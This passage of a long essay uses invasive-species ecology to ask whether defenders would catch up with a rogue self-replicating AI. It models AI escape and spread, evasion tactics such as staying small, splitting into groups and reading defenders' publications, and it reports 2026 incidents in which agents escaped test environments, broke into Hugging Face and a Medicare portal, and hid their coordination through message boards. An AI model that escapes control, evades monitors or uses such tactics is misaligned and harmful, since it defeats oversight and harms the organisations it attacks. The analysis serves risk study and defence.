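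Crofton weed (*Ageratina adenophora*), which has invaded much of southwestern China, seems to benefit little from its fungi. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Virulence and Host Range of Fungi Associated With the Invasive Plant*, collected 213 samples of one family of fungi from 18 sites in Yunnan. They fixed discs of 131 of these fungi to small wounds on the leaves of Crofton weed and 14 native plants, and measured the diseased area a week later. Some made large spots on every plant, and one group did more damage to native plants, but in general the fungi harmed Crofton weed more than the native plants. Chen and colleagues think these fungi are unlikely to give the weed an advantage and may eventually slow or stop its spread.

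The sample may exaggerate this difference, because 145 of the 213 fungi came from Crofton weed, and a fungus that lives on a plant is likely to be good at infecting it. The size of a spot on a wounded leaf is also a poor measure of harm to the whole plant. The result still fits the model. If enemies attack the invader more than twice as strongly as the native, the native's loss in the worked example falls below 0.4 a year and the native survives.

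In the western United States, a fungus called "black fingers of death" kills seeds of cheatgrass, an invasive annual, and spreads to native grasses such as squirreltail. Earlier models had predicted that it could help the two species coexist, eliminate either one, or favour whichever arrived first, depending on how easily it spread and how well each grass tolerated it. *Despite spillover, a shared pathogen promotes native plant persistence* tested those predictions with a population model of the two grasses and found that the fungus helped the native persist. Finding an invader's disease on a native plant is therefore weak evidence that the disease helps the invader.

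### Parasite spillback in animals

Zoologists have better evidence that introduced species carry native parasites. Kelly, Paterson and colleagues (2009), in *Parasite spillback*, gathered surveys of 40 introduced animals, from insects to mammals. On average, each had acquired 6.3 native parasite species, which made up 67 per cent of all its parasites. At least 38 of the 40 had acquired parasites that also infect more than one native animal.

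Spillback occurs only if the parasite can reproduce in its new host and get out again. If it can't, the introduced species may reduce infection in native animals, because parasites that enter it are lost. Kelly and colleagues describe several introduced animals that are good hosts. In Lake Moreno in Argentina, introduced trout make up 2.9 per cent of the fish but produce nearly a quarter of the eggs of a native intestinal worm, because more of the worms mature in them. European starlings in North America are twice as effective a source of a native encephalitis virus as any of the 11 native birds in one comparison, although more of the starlings die from it.

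There is less evidence of harm to native populations. When the variegated leafhopper spread through Californian vineyards, the native grape leafhopper declined. A native wasp kills the eggs of both but prefers those of the native, and it parasitised a larger share of native eggs where the invader was more common. African cichlid fish arrived in Mexico's Lake Chichancanab in 1988. Six of the seven native pupfish species then declined steeply, and one disappeared from the lake. A native parasitic worm had infected at most a quarter of the fish in any of these species, but six or seven years later it infected 90 to 100 per cent. The birds that spread the worm also ate the cichlids. The cichlids don't eat other fish, but they may have taken the pupfish's food, so the worm may not have caused the decline.

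In a field experiment in California, more than twice as many native grasses caught yellow dwarf viruses when they grew among introduced annual grasses. The aphids that carry the viruses preferred the introduced grasses and had more young on them. The experiment did not establish whether the viruses were native or whether the extra infections reduced the native grass populations.

### When the effect should fail

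Dickie and colleagues expect spillover to be weak or absent in several situations. An invader with little biomass can't feed many enemies. In the worked example, if the habitat had room for only five invaders instead of 100, the native would fall from 20 plants to 17 instead of disappearing. Enemies that live only on the invader can't attack its neighbours. Distantly related plants should share fewer enemies, which fits the New Zealand finding that related plants are more likely to share pathogens. An enemy that is abundant only when the native is dormant may also do it little harm.

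They expect the effect to strengthen over time, as the invader becomes more common, gathers more enemies and perhaps loses some of its defences. Nobody has shown this in the field, and most of the conditions are predictions they extended from enemy release research to spillover. Specialist enemies may not be safe for native species either. An enemy with a narrow host range may harm the few natives it can use more than a generalist would, because a generalist spreads its attacks over many species.

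None of these studies removed the shared enemy from a wild community and then followed the invader and its native neighbours for several years. Kelly and colleagues describe a version of this test for animals, in which researchers would reduce parasites only in the introduced host and see whether infection fell and numbers rose in the native host. The right response would still depend on where the enemy came from. If the parasite came with the invader, treating or removing the invader should usually be enough. A native parasite also survives in its native hosts, so managers would probably have to control infection in both the invader and those hosts.

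## The argument that defenders would catch up with rogue AI, premise by premise

Writers on AI safety have compared dangerous AI to an invasive species. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that AI systems could adapt far faster than people and out-compete them, as invasive species out-compete native ones. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the same comparison. Both use it to explain why an AI might spread, but neither discusses what happens to invasive species after they spread.

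No published work seems to ask whether a rogue AI would gather enemies as an introduced plant does. The closest is by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, who use the equations of population ecology to ask when a group of misaligned AI agents (AI systems that act on their own with software tools) would grow or die out. Their model includes losses to detection and shutdown, but the share of agents lost stays the same however many there are, so defenders don't gather in the model. The argument below is therefore a reconstruction from the ecology and from writing on defending against AI.

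### The four premises

1. A rogue AI starts with an advantage because no defence is tuned to it.
2. Defenders gather as it spreads.
3. The gathered defenders bring it under control.
4. They do this before it causes irreversible harm.

The last premise depends on how long defenders take to catch up, which needs its own evidence. The other premises depend on how closely human defenders resemble insects and fungi, and how closely a rogue AI resembles a weed.

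In its 2024 post on the rogue replication threat model, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the kind of rogue AI that the argument depends on. In this scenario, an AI system escapes its developer's control, earns or steals money, buys computing power with it, runs more copies of itself and avoids attempts to shut it down. METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing large. Researchers have since shown parts of the process in experiments. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), several models, all publicly available, completed the whole sequence from breaking into a computer to running a copy there.

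### Whether a rogue AI would start ahead

Evidence from introduced species moderately supports the first premise. Recent arrivals often have fewer or weaker enemies, but the invasive plants in the Michigan garden succeeded without this advantage. Enemy release also helps a species only if enemies held it back in its native range.

A rogue AI would easily meet that requirement. While it runs on its developer's computers, staff can watch what it does, limit its access and delete it. Once it spreads to other computers, there is "no single off switch" and nobody owns the spreading population, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

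But the rest of the internet has defenders too. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes how banks use software that flags unusual payments within milliseconds and how email providers filter out fraudulent messages. These defences resemble generalist enemies, since they react to suspicious behaviour whoever is behind it. They should work best against an AI that behaves like the criminals they were built to stop, just as insects from native oaks take most readily to similar foreign oaks. An AI that stole cloud accounts would be fairly familiar, because criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. An AI with new methods would meet fewer effective defences, like the horse chestnut leaf miner, which had no native counterpart in Europe.

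Defenders also have an advantage that insects lack, because the developer would usually still have a copy of the escaped model. Its staff could run that copy in a sealed test environment to learn how it hides and what fools it. They could do some of this before any escape, whereas insects can't adapt to a plant before it arrives. The developer would probably also have far more computing power than the rogue AI, which should therefore fall behind newer models unless the whole industry slows down.

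The most capable models are also hard to run elsewhere. A rogue system would have to copy its weights, the very large file of numbers that makes up a trained model, or recreate them, and it might then need specialised equipment to run. These obstacles do little to stop an agent built on a public model, because anyone can download the weights, but defenders can also download and study them.

Other differences help the AI. In the essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, October 2025), the security specialists Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron argue that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI could tip it further. They warn that defenders can no longer count on having time to fix a flaw after it becomes known. An AI can look for flaws during an attack, where human attackers might have needed months of preparation.

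Defenders may also fail to recognise what is attacking them. *Infinite Potential*, from the US policy research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants advised the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. Prey can also fail to recognise a predator they have never met, but a government's mistake could be worse because it might blame another country.

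The premise probably holds for an AI that has just escaped, although its lead would be smaller than "no defence" suggests. The size of that lead depends on how unfamiliar its methods are, which nobody can know in advance.

### Whether defenders would gather as it spread

This premise has the strongest biological support, since introduced plants gain enemy species over time and as their range grows, probably because they encounter more potential enemies. A spreading AI should also encounter more people who could act against it. It would leave more victims, stolen accounts and unexplained computing bills, each giving someone a reason to investigate.

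Human defenders should gather much faster than insects do. A soapberry bug with a better beak for a new fruit passes that beak only to its descendants. A researcher who finds out how an AI gets into a system can tell everyone at once, and thousands of organisations can use the same fix. Unlike biological enemies, people can also prepare for a threat before they meet it.

AI tools could speed this up further. In August 2025, seven teams in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 54 new flaws in a target system with four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security. The essay imagines this developing in four overlapping phases:

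- AI makes flaw-hunting faster and opens it to more people.
- Teams turn their tools into products and services that companies can use routinely.
- Software makers check for flaws and fix them automatically before releasing a program.
- Organisations repair the software they run without waiting for the maker.

Schneier and his co-authors call all of this speculation, and they point out that repairs made by customers could introduce errors or legal disputes.

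A fix helps only those who install it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations that lag behind in security, points out that defenders gain an advantage from higher spending only if they actually spend the money. A rogue AI could survive on the computers of organisations with poor security long after large companies had shut it out, much as a weed persists on unmanaged roadsides. Defenders also don't always cooperate. A company may prefer to keep a break-in quiet, and governments may distrust each other's evidence. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers and governments improve coordination between sectors and countries.

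The AI could learn from whatever defenders publish. If a security company describes the pattern of network traffic that reveals an AI, the AI can read the description and change the pattern. A plant has no way to find out which of its leaf chemicals attracts a beetle. Defenders therefore have to choose between publishing what they find, where the AI can read it, and sharing it only with a trusted few, which leaves others exposed.

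A rogue AI could gather helpers as well as enemies, as some foreign trees in the Czech parks seem to have gathered partner fungi. An AI with money could hire people to rent computers, receive deliveries or set up companies, and some of them might not know they were working for an AI. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* considers mutualism, in which both sides gain, as one way humans and advanced AI could coexist without catastrophe. People who profit from a rogue AI would also have a reason to protect it.

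### An AI that stays small

If enemies gather through contact, a rogue AI that ran on a few computers and attacked nobody would meet few defenders. A plant confined to one garden also has few enemies, but it does little harm there. An AI might use its time in hiding to save money, look for weak points or wait for better equipment. It could then spread suddenly, before defenders had any experience of it. The argument that defenders would catch up depends on their noticing an AI before it becomes dangerous, but a cautious AI could try to stay hidden until it was dangerous.

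Staying small has a cost, though, which Crawley and Tanaka make clear. In their model, N agents work together on getting access to more computers, and each joint attempt succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds κ new agents for every existing one. During each attempt the group also loses a share μ of its agents, because they run out of money, lose access or get caught. The change in numbers over one attempt is

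N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

so the group grows only if p(N) is greater than μ/κ. Crawley and Tanaka assume that larger groups succeed more often, because members can explore different ways in and share what they find. If a group of a tested size N₀ succeeds with probability p₀, then a group of size N succeeds with probability

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where β measures how much each increase in size helps. In their example, a group of 16 succeeds 10 per cent of the time but needs to succeed 20 per cent of the time to replace its losses, and β is 0.035. Groups of fewer than about 463 agents shrink, and larger ones grow. Ecologists call this threshold a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with Bowen in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish on its own.

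In this example, a small hidden group would die out if it lost agents as fast as a large one, but the point of hiding is to lose fewer. Suppose each success adds one agent for every existing agent, so κ is 1. If the group of 16 cut its losses from 20 per cent to 9 per cent, it would grow despite succeeding only 10 per cent of the time. A few hidden copies might also do serious harm without growing in number.

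An AI could instead divide itself into many small groups that use different methods and never communicate. Defenders who found one group would learn little about the rest, but the groups would lose the benefits of working together. In the example, one group of 1,000 agents would grow, while 20 separate groups of 50 would all shrink. Social insects face a similar tradeoff, because those that mix freely share diseases as well as food.

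Crawley and Tanaka mention that larger populations might be easier to detect but leave this out of their equations. Adding it shows how quickly defenders would have to gather. In their example with κ at 1, suppose that losses stay at 20 per cent up to 1,000 agents and then rise by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in population. Just above 1,000 agents, the success rate rises by only about 6 points per tenfold increase, so losses overtake it and the population settles at about 3,500. If losses rise by only 3 points per tenfold increase, the success rate pulls further ahead of them and the population keeps growing, even though more defenders are pursuing it.

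So more defenders on a larger AI population isn't enough, because the agents also benefit from their numbers. The threshold in the example is also very sensitive to small changes:

| Change to the example | Threshold for growth |
|---|---|
| None | about 460 agents |
| Defenders raise losses from 20 to 25 per cent | about 2,900 |
| Better security halves the success rate of 16 agents, from 10 to 5 per cent | about 2,200 |
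| A better model raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 per cent | about 90 |

Crawley and Tanaka designed the model to clarify the problem, and nobody has measured β for agents trying to spread, so these figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Their evidence that larger groups do better comes from other tasks, such as reproducing software with up to 1,024 agents, and OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. The assumption that agents would cooperate is better supported. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents set up a message board on internal systems, shared what they had found and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside companies. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers test larger and larger groups in controlled conditions before deploying them, which would give defenders some experience of a spreading AI before one escaped.

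### Whether gathered defenders would bring control

This premise has the weakest biological support. Japanese stiltgrass remains widespread despite its leaf fungi. The crazy ants collapsed mainly because of one parasite, and nobody has shown that a growing number of mild enemies can cause such a collapse. The number of companies, agencies and laws directed against a rogue AI would therefore be a poor guide to whether they could control it. It would matter more whether any of them could attack something the AI can't do without.

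Defenders could choose such a target deliberately. Computing power is probably a rogue AI's closest equivalent to the seeds that the weevil destroyed in the shrub example, since each new copy needs some. A rogue AI also needs electricity, and usually money. An owner who finds it on a machine can disconnect and erase the machine, which removes that copy completely, while a caterpillar usually leaves the plant alive. Cloud companies can close accounts, and banks can freeze payments.

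The AI's copies could also share a weakness, as the genetically similar crazy ants did. Copies of one model should tend to react similarly to the same trick, so a method that exposed one might expose many. If the copies used a shared message board, defenders who found it could read their plans or post false information.

Human defenders can also continue after their target becomes rare. In the equations of Sheppard and colleagues, natural enemies starve as the invader declines, which lets some invaders survive. People can keep paying for a search until they find the last copy of a rogue AI. But budgets can shrink when attacks stop, and then human defenders would decline along with their target, as natural enemies do.

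A rogue AI could adapt more directly than an introduced plant, which evolves only when some individuals leave more offspring than others. The AI could buy the same security software as its victims, test its methods against that software and send the ones that worked to every copy. It could also deliberately give its copies different habits, which would remove the weakness that made crazy ants so vulnerable.

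An AI might change in ways that help it avoid control even without planning to. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems whose parts and learning rules can themselves evolve may soon emerge. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the open environment does. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, their argument implies that any imperfect control over AI reproduction favours the systems best at escaping it. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in the same way. If defenders remove nine copies in ten, the survivors will tend to be the ones hardest to find.

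Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that the outcome depends on what the environment selects for and who controls reproduction. This is a fair objection to the idea that all AI will drift towards escape, but it is less reassuring about a rogue AI, which by definition already reproduces without permission. Selection also requires the copies to differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Exact copies of one model differ little, though changes to their instructions or stored notes could add some variation.

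### Clearing out an AI that has already spread

Defenders can't switch off the computers a rogue AI is using unless they know which ones they are. Some companies rent out powerful processors without checking who the customer is, and an AI could spread its work over many of them. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, considered how governments could respond to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. He looked at shutting down parts of the internet, sending a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one, and exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy electronics. He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective.

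Cutting internet connections could slow the AI and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. However, the internet has many alternative routes, so a shutdown would probably be incomplete. It would also severely disrupt essential services such as food deliveries and hospitals, while an AI copy might only need to wait. The shutdown could therefore hurt people more than the AI, just as a native plant can suffer more than an invader from enemies they share.

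A hunting AI would be more precise, but Vermeer considers it speculative and warns that people might lose control of it too. Biologists had a similar problem with the foreign parasitoids they released in North America, some of which began attacking native insects. But most did not, and parasitoids can't plan, so their record is probably a poor guide to how often a hunting AI would misbehave.

Governments might also respond by shutting down as many powerful AI systems as they can. This would remove some hiding places, but it would also take away the AI that defenders use. A rogue copy that survived would then face only human opponents and older software. Defenders would do better to keep some well-controlled systems running, though they would have to decide which ones to trust while a related system was attacking them.

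### Offence and defence as both sides invest more

The best theoretical case for control comes from research on the offence-defence balance, which compares how much attackers and defenders must invest to win. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks on flawed software, growing investment helps the attacker at first, then helps the defender once investment is high enough.

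A small example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker and a defender work equally hard, so each independently finds any given flaw with the same probability f. The defender fixes whatever it finds, and the attack works if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − f × (1 − f))^10

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attack works |
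|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9 per cent |

The attacker does best when both sides search for flaws moderately well. If both search badly, the attacker rarely finds any, and if both search very well, the defender has already fixed nearly all of them. If AI makes both sides much better at finding flaws, defenders could therefore have a bad period followed by a much safer one, which is roughly the pattern expected under the catching-up argument.

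The result depends on both sides improving together. If the attacker finds 99 per cent of the flaws and the defender only 50 per cent, the attack works 99.9 per cent of the time. Organisations that don't invest in defence face this problem in practice. Real programs also gain new flaws with every update, so defenders can never finish removing them.

The models in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* also describe whether an attack gets in, which is only part of controlling a rogue AI. Secure software would make it harder for the AI to take over new computers but wouldn't remove copies from computers the AI rents. In the Crawley and Tanaka model, better security raises the threshold for growth (see the table of thresholds), but an AI already above the threshold keeps growing unless it also loses agents faster.

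Some fields may favour attackers however much defenders invest. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very good one might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The paper adds that if AI reached a ceiling in some field, the best-funded defenders could no longer stay ahead by having better systems, and safety would depend on whether the field favoured attack or defence. A rogue AI could choose a field that favours attack.

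Work on defence can help attackers directly, too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that both sides can use tools for finding software flaws, and that how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question. It cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. Nouri still thinks governments should fund AI built for defence, which he calls a digital immune system, because export controls and promises by developers can't keep up with technology that is easy to copy. He expects the contest to continue indefinitely, like the one between vaccines and the pathogens that evolve to evade them, so he is promising less than control.

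The word "balance" also has several possible meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists the amount of damage, the difficulty of attacking and the temptation to attack first, among others. Defenders could therefore improve on one and lose ground on another. For example, attacks might become harder and rarer while the few that succeed do more damage. Ecologists face a similar problem when a plant gains many enemy species but loses no more of its leaves.

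### Adapting without control

Some policy work on advanced AI aims to make societies harder to harm, whether or not anyone can remove the threat. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a proposal to protect critical infrastructure so well that even a superintelligent AI would fail to do harm. Such protection would also work against criminals, hostile states and companies that use an obedient AI, and it wouldn't require anyone to prevent an AI from escaping.

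But people could limit the damage from a rogue AI without controlling it, just as black snakes protected themselves from cane toads by no longer eating them. Backup systems, insurance and manual controls for power stations would reduce the harm from an attack even if every copy of the AI survived.

That result might be acceptable with toads, which become less dangerous over time. It is riskier with an AI that can use the quiet period to improve. Governments and companies that no longer lost much money to a rogue AI might also stop looking for it.

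## How long catching up takes, in ecosystems and against AI systems

Even if defenders could eventually control a rogue AI, they would have to do so before it caused irreversible harm, which is the argument's fourth premise. The enemies of introduced species take from two to about a thousand years to catch up. Even the slow ones can succeed because their hosts run out of room to spread. A rogue AI might run out of room too, but it might also keep improving, and then defenders would have to improve faster.

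### Biological times in years and generations

Years are a poor unit for comparing an ant with a tree, so the table also gives times in host generations. The generation lengths are rough assumptions. For the ants, a generation means one yearly cycle of raising young.

| Change | Years | Assumed host generation | Host generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny crazy ants disappear from a site after infection | 2 to 7 | 1 year | 2 to 7 |
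| Giant hogweed loses ground at a site | about 30 | 4 years | about 8 |
| Introduced woody plants in Europe match the average native in number of enemies | about 180 | 25 years | about 7 |
| Introduced non-woody plants in Europe do the same | about 300 | 3 years | about 100 |
| Pathogens on European plants in the United States level off | about 1,000 | 3 years | about 330 |

Only the first two rows involve an invader becoming less common, while the others count enemy species. The ants' figure starts when the parasite reaches a site, so it leaves out any years the ants lived there uninfected.

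Enemies usually breed faster than the plants they attack. An insect with three generations a year goes through 75 in the 25 years a tree takes to replace itself, so the insect can adapt to the tree before the tree evolves a response. With a rogue AI, the defenders would be the slower side. A program can copy itself in minutes or hours, while a company may need days to notice a problem and weeks to fix it.

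### Why slow enemies can catch up

Suppose an introduced shrub covers 10 hectares, doubles its area every five years and has room for a million hectares. It would fill that space after 16.6 doublings, or about 83 years. Suppose also that its enemies double in number every 140 years, as pathogens on European plants in the United States seem to. In those 83 years the enemies would increase by only half, while the shrub's area would grow 100,000-fold. From these rates, one would expect the enemies never to catch up.

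But the shrub then runs out of room to spread, while its enemies go on accumulating. If controlling it takes four times as much enemy pressure, and pressure rises with the number of enemy species, the enemies bring it under control 280 years later. Assuming that pressure rises with the number of species is generous, since damage rises much less predictably than the species count. Still, because the invader's spread is limited, its enemies have time to catch up without having to grow faster than it once did.

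### When a defender closes the gap

The same reasoning works for any two sides whose strength grows by repeated doubling. Suppose the attacker starts G times stronger than the defender and doubles its strength every A months, while the defender doubles every D months. After t months, the attacker's strength is G × 2^(t/A) and the defender's is 2^(t/D). Setting these equal and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

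t = log2(G) ÷ (1/D − 1/A)

The defender catches up only if its doubling time is shorter than the attacker's. Suppose the attacker starts eight times ahead, a gap of three doublings. If the attacker doubles every 4 months and the defender every 3, the defender gains 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 of a doubling each month and draws level after 36 months. If both double every 4 months, the attacker stays eight times ahead.

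| Defender's doubling time, with G = 8 and A = 4 months | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 36 months |
| 3.5 months | 84 months |
| 3.9 months | 468 months (39 years) |
| 4 months | never |

The catch-up time depends much more on the difference between the two rates than on the head start. Doubling the head start to 16 adds 12 months to the original 36 months, but slowing the defender from 3 months to 3.5 adds 48.

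This is a simplification, because no single number measures the strength of an attacker or a defender, and neither side would improve at a constant rate for years. Defenders could also draw level without gaining control. The attacker is ahead for all 36 months, and might need only one of them to do something irreversible.

If the attacker stops improving, 1/A becomes zero and the time is D × log2(G). A defender that doubles every four months then catches up in a year, when otherwise it never would. The shrub is in this situation, and an escaped model that couldn't train itself would be too.

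A rogue AI could avoid that fate by switching to better models as companies publish them. It would then improve about as fast as public models do, and there would be no reason to expect defenders using the same models to gain on it. An AI that could improve itself might pull further ahead. The fourth premise therefore depends more on whether a rogue AI could keep improving outside its developer's control than on how large its lead would be.

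### The Hugging Face break-in

Several AI agents attacked outside organisations in 2026, which gives some evidence of how quickly defenders react. In July, OpenAI was testing models on hacking tasks. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the tasks. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

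Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. Stopping it took two days from detection, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Its staff had tried to analyse more than 17,000 logged events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they used a model they could run themselves, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

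OpenAI took longer to realise that the agents were its own. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, staff contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had taken the same ones. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began.

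The agents had been misbehaving for much longer. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the earlier events from a talk by OpenAI. An agent first attacked Artifactory, the company's internal store of software packages, on 8 May, 73 days before OpenAI connected the events. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the stolen credentials, deleted the messages the agents had left for one another and fixed the flaw they had used. By 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate.

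Stopping them for good also took time. Although OpenAI owned the computers and the models, it needed nine days to reach the last copy on its own systems. It reported that all work with that family of models was shut down by 23 July, and it stopped training and running the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case shows how long a warning can take to arrive. On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the response using emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

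OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. On 10 September the team emailed the Australian agency in charge of the portal, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff read the message about 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the break-in nine days after the email arrived.

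So the government first heard of the break-in 83 days after it happened. OpenAI found it during a review that began after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's own systems had missed it. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the official investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

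### Later cases

Outsiders found some of the other activity. In August, researchers noticed that agents linked to OpenAI had been using a German website to exchange information, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026). Reuters made this public on 4 September, and volunteers began searching for similar sites. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) reports that six independent investigations found more than ten within a week, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that investigators kept finding more. This is the best example from 2026 of defenders gathering quickly, because once people knew what to look for, they took only days to find sites that everyone had missed for months.

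Developers also became faster at noticing trouble on their own systems, though they didn't always stop it. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli report that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI agent that got onto the internet from an isolated test environment. Monitoring software flagged it within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent ran for more than two hours. The same report describes a January break-in by an early version of Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic found it only in August, although it had already done one review.

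On 20 September, another OpenAI model got round its network restrictions during training, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the incident. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on that post, adds that OpenAI has built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. That is much shorter than nine days, but it doesn't include the time before somebody gives the command.

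On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that owns a well-known set of mathematics problems. A company called Trajectory Labs had told them to obtain answers to problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. Epoch AI noticed the probing. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account of reporting by BleepingComputer, reports that the researchers then moved the experiment to a copy of the site, but some agents recognised the substitution and found the real server again. After the researchers blocked direct access, the agents tried other routes. The incident became public on 16 November, 27 days after it began.

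In the most recent case, the agent's owner did not cooperate with the defenders. In late October, an unknown attacker began using an agent to look for a way into Perplexity, an AI search company, and get cloud credentials that would give access to advanced AI models. On 2 November the agent switched to rapid sweeps, peaking at about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's AI agent platform flagged the probing, its access checks blocked every attempt, and the probing stopped within a week, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026).

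Perplexity's team found the attacker's server while the attack was still going on and learned that the agent had succeeded against two other companies. At one, it used an old token to take administrator control of a customer's workspace. At the other, it installed a program that collected passwords and other secrets over 15 hours. Since the same agent failed against Perplexity, which was prepared, the average speed of defenders may matter less than how many slow ones an attacker can reach.

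Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 public incidents of agents doing harm that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure as 70 days. This measures how long companies took to tell the public, and many will have stopped the agent sooner. But the list includes incidents from as late as September 2026 and was compiled by the end of October, so it leaves out recent incidents whose owners had not yet disclosed them, as well as any that nobody found. Both omissions make the median look shorter than it is.

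### Why these cases are weak evidence

Nearly all these agents had an identifiable owner who could stop them. OpenAI's agents ran on computers that OpenAI paid for, and they had no money or machines of their own when it cut them off. A rogue AI that supported itself would have no such owner, so stopping it would take longer than the response times above. Perplexity's attacker was closer to this case, but a person presumably set the agent's goal and kept its server running. Nobody outside Perplexity knows whether its defences ended the probing or the attacker moved on.

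These times could also overestimate how long defenders will take. Few people were watching for agents on government portals or disused websites before the summer of 2026, but many are now. The agents also did little lasting damage, so their victims had less reason to investigate than they would have had after a theft or sabotage.

Sceptics doubt that the incidents reveal much about rogue AI. Goncalves De Oliviera, in *What do the latest “rogue AI” security incidents mean for businesses?*, points out that the behaviour emerged in safety tests and that publicity about it helps the developers, who can present themselves as responsible. Any stricter rules that follow may also be harder for smaller competitors to meet. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In a similar test it ran later with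 the software and instructions that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Reuters noted that the agents' use of other websites as message boards did not amount to hacking, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the effect of the Medicare breach "relatively minor".

The sceptics are probably right that the July attack on Hugging Face depended on an unusual test. But the Medicare agent was doing ordinary research when it ignored a refusal, although it lacked the safeguards of a public model. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that accusation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from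 misaligned models* describes the break-in as the most severe of its kind that the company has identified from its models.

Counts of incidents don't settle the argument either. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 in March. More people were looking for incidents by August, so part of the rise may come from closer attention, just as well-studied plants have longer lists of recorded enemies.

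### Computer worms

Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, are a better guide to what happens when nobody can switch the attacker off. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the Conficker worm in October 2008, about a month before the worm appeared. By January 2009, the worm had infected nearly nine million computers, according to an estimate by the Finnish security company F-Secure, and millions of people had still not installed the fix.

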